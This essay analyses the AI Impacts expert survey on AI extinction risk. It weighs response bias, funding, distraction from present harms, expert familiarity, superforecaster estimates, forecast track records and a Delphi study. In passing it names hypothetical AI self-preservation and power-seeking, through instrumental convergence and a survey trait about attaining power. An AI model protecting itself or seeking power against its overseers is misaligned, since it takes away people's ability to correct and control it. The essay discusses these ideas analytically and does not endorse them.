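We can't tell from the survey whether the median AI researcher would put the chance of extinction at 5 percent rather than 3 or 4. The evidence that a substantial minority of researchers take the risk seriously is much stronger. Even if only a quarter of non-respondents would say 5 percent or more, 30 percent of all the researchers contacted would, or about 5,500 people. The true share would be that low only if worried researchers had replied at more than three times the rate of the others, a bigger difference than any the surveyors measured.

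### When the audience selects itself

Differences that large do occur when people know who is running a survey or what it is about. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and met the same objection as AI Impacts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

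To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. The three who did all expected human-level AI sooner than the average for their group, which gave no support to the idea that non-respondents were more sceptical. But three people are too few to settle the question, and the comparison covered only dates, not the risk of catastrophe.

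Response rates differed widely among the four groups. Among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, 65 percent replied, compared with 10 percent of members of a Greek AI association. The conference group was also the most worried, giving an existential catastrophe a mean probability of 24 percent, compared with 6 percent in the Greek group and 8 percent among 100 highly cited AI researchers. The mean for all respondents was 18 percent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, would lower it to about 12 percent.

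The effect was even stronger at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people who had come to hear Soares, the president of MIRI, discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They adapted their question from the main extinction question in the AI Impacts survey. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both polls was between 40 and 60 percent. Kestin and Soares note that they had asked the audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and that AI had advanced considerably since 2023, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole difference between the two surveys. But everyone in the room had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, whereas the researchers on AI Impacts' list had received an email about "the future of AI progress"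 and an offer of $50.

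## Is such a survey useful, or does it serve an agenda?

Better wording and a higher response rate would not have satisfied all of the survey's critics. Some distrusted its funders, Tim van Erven thought talk of extinction was itself harmful, and Thomas Dietterich doubted that the respondents' numbers meant much.

### Who paid for the survey

Grace and colleagues name two funders in the journal version of their paper: Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in effective altruism (EA), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Open Philanthropy recommended a $345,000 grant to AI Impacts for an expert survey, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It also recommended $620,000 over two years for AI Impacts' general operations.

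Scientific American named Effective Altruism (EA) Funds, which provided only a small share of AI Impacts' funding. EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* lists $75,000 from EA Funds up to July 2022, out of a total of at least $955,000. The rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, which got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's collapse in November 2022 badly damaged EA's public standing, and is probably part of the background to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's remark that "EA's reputation is deteriorating, and backlash is coming."

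The critics were right that organisations worried about extinction paid for a survey about extinction, and Grace didn't deny it. She told Scientific American that if the complaint was "that we are EAs, it's probably hard to head off". She also said that she doesn't know what all her colleagues believe about the risk, and that their views are more varied than people think.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, she agrees that funding is a reasonable concern in general, but gives two reasons why it shouldn't matter here. Money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the group has little need to please any particular funder. Much of the survey's budget also went to respondents, and she argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to the funders to reintroduce it.

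The first reason is weak. The money may be easy to find because several funders share the same concern. The second is better, but it only addresses who answered the survey, and the critics in Scientific American were worried about the questions.

Grace also pointed to her essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) as evidence of an open mind. The essay sets out the usual argument for extinction risk and then looks for weaknesses in it. According to the argument, superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, those goals would probably conflict with human values, and the systems could outcompete people. Her objections include that "goal-directed" is a vague term and that an AI's goals might not be so different from ours. AI Impacts (2022) counted sixteen weaknesses in the essay's list. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) rebut the essay point by point in *Response to Katja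 Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They maintain that earlier work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

The essay makes it hard to portray Grace as a campaigner who ignores the other side, but it doesn't show that her questionnaire was neutral. The respondents who read Stuart Russell's argument were not shown any of her sixteen counterarguments with it.

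### A motive for bias and evidence of bias

A funder with a stake in the answer gives surveyors a motive for bias, which is a good reason to check their work. But to show that the results are biased, a critic has to find something wrong with the survey itself.

Grace and colleagues made this fairly easy to check. They preregistered the survey and its analysis, meaning they filed their plans in advance so others could see any later changes. They also published the full questionnaire and the anonymised answers, so anyone can recalculate the median.

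The surveyors also reported several results that an alarmist would have had little reason to publish. Of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55 percent thought those concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39 percent of respondents chose something faster than the current pace and 35 percent chose something slower. Of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, respondents thought "take actions to attain power" was the least likely, though a prominent argument for extinction risk depends on AI systems doing this.

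The funders may still have influenced the choice of subject. Open Philanthropy supported the survey because it fits a programme on AI risk, and a funder interested in wages or privacy would probably have paid for different questions. Grace and colleagues also thank dozens of people for help with the research, including Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but don't explain what help each person gave. Readers can reasonably conclude that people worried about extinction decided what to ask, but there is no sign that they changed the answers.

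### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Van Erven called vague ideas about extinction a "smokescreen" for problems that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint from 2023, when the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Grace disagrees that the two concerns compete. She told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

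The questionnaire gave plenty of room to other harms. About half the respondents, 1,345 people, rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern were highest for these five:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% |
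| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals came seventh and tenth in the paper's ranking of concerns. Grace and colleagues warn that people may call something concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. So a low rank is compatible with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

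Most journalists chose the extinction figure over these results for their headlines, so van Erven's complaint applies more to the coverage than to the survey.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether such coverage crowds out other concerns. The first began on 1 February 2024, six days after the Scientific American article. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various effects of AI.

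The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.

One result did give some support to van Erven's view. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants and found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction. The uncertainty range for the second figure is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large distraction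 effect is unlikely, though a tiny one is possible.

These experiments measured what the public thought after reading a few headlines. Critics also worry about what governments regulate and which research gets funded. Regulators and funders have limited time and money, no matter how many risks concern them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can draw attention away from documented harms.

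*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument about institutions. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't mean it distracted anyone from present harms. AI companies, for example, have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. Van Erven may still be right about particular regulators or funders, but he gave no example, and the experiments are evidence against the broader claim about public opinion.

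### Are the respondents only guessing?

Dietterich's main objection is that most respondents are not analysing the risk carefully. Scientific American noted that nobody asks them to justify their predictions. Dietterich would prefer to "fund research to carefully assess each risk and benefit".

Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their respondents "were AI experts, not forecasting experts", and that nobody has an established method for making such predictions. They cite research in which specialists forecast poorly even within their own subject. They also point out that when answers vary this widely, few can be close to the truth.

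A group's average can still be better than most of its members' answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But errors that people share don't cancel out. If the percentage format leads many people to write 5 when they have no number in mind, as the experiment with example odds suggests it might, then asking thousands more people will make the average more precise without correcting the error.

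Grace gives two reasons for surveying researchers anyway. First, people have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That could reassure the public if it were true, but the survey shows that some researchers do worry. This reason holds even if every number is a poor forecast, because it depends only on what researchers believe.

Her second reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to speed up or restrict a technology is already relying on a guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She may be right, but that doesn't settle whose guesses to use, and AI researchers are only one possible group.

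Grace and Dietterich disagree less than the article made it seem. Grace writes in the FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

### How much do AI researchers know about the risk?

Being an expert on AI doesn't necessarily mean knowing the arguments about extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how familiar they were with several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate aims, such as protecting themselves. It is a central part of many arguments for extinction risk. Yet 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent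 knew it fairly well or better. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.)

This supports Dietterich, since people who don't know the main argument can hardly have weighed it. But people who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). This doesn't suggest that ignorance inflates the numbers. Field thinks unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but it's also possible that people don't read about the subject because they already find it silly. Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read, three of which warned about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed.

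The sample was small, only about one in ten of those contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in it came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work. Since those researchers know the terms well, familiarity among ordinary AI researchers is probably lower than the survey found. Of the academics, 70 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

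### What skilled forecasters say

If AI researchers lack forecasting skill, one could ask people who have it. Karger and colleagues did this in 2022 in their tournament on existential risk, which included 88 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. These were the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them:

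| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' and not far from the 5 percent in AI Impacts' 100-year question, which covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction. So the survey's figure is fairly typical of AI experts, and much higher than that of people chosen for their forecasting ability.

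The superforecasters' estimate is a good reason to doubt the 5 percent, but it is not a reliable replacement for it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers came soon enough to score, and nobody has a record of predicting events almost eighty years ahead. They may also know less about AI than the survey's respondents.

### How the survey's dated forecasts have turned out

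Some of the survey's other forecasts can already be checked. The surveyors asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and about 250 people answered for each.

One task in the survey was to solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance only at some point after 2047, later than the date it gave for high-level machine intelligence. An OpenAI model did it in less than three years, when it disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Another OpenAI model later received about 4,000 problems and produced hundreds of manuscripts, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New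 Math from OpenAI*.

Respondents did better on software. They gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that handles payments, given a set of specifications. As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that forecast looks sound, or slightly too cautious.

The respondents have not always underestimated the pace of progress, either. Later respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey had also covered, so they evidently thought most of the earlier forecasts were too optimistic.

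This record is a reason to distrust the survey's dates, especially in mathematics, but it doesn't show whether 5 percent is too high or too low. Solving a hard problem shows what an AI system can do, while extinction would also depend on the system's goals, who controls it, and whether people respond to early accidents. Faster progress might lead one person to raise the estimate, because it leaves less time to prepare, and another to lower it, because capable systems have already arrived without causing extinction.

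Waiting until 2100 won't settle which estimate was better either. The superforecasters in effect gave humanity a 99.62 percent chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then, and the AI experts gave it 97 percent. Because both groups expected humanity to survive, its survival would be almost no evidence for one estimate over the other.

### A more structured way of asking

The Delphi method addresses part of Dietterich's complaint. Experts answer questions anonymously, give their reasons, read what the others wrote and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

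The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and each rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if no new precautions are taken. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 percent for false information, and both were among the five most severe risks. With precautions, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12 percent, but every risk stayed above 5 percent. This format lets experts take present and future harms equally seriously, and it is closer to the policy-relevant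 analysis Dietterich wanted, although it doesn't show which precautions would work.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants specialise in AI risk and are not proven forecasters. Some nominated themselves, and they may be more worried than other experts. Of those the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20 percent completed the survey. Reading other people's reasons can correct misunderstandings but can't produce new evidence.

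The study also asked about much smaller disasters than AI Impacts did. A "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so the study's percentages can't be used to confirm or correct the 5 percent figure.
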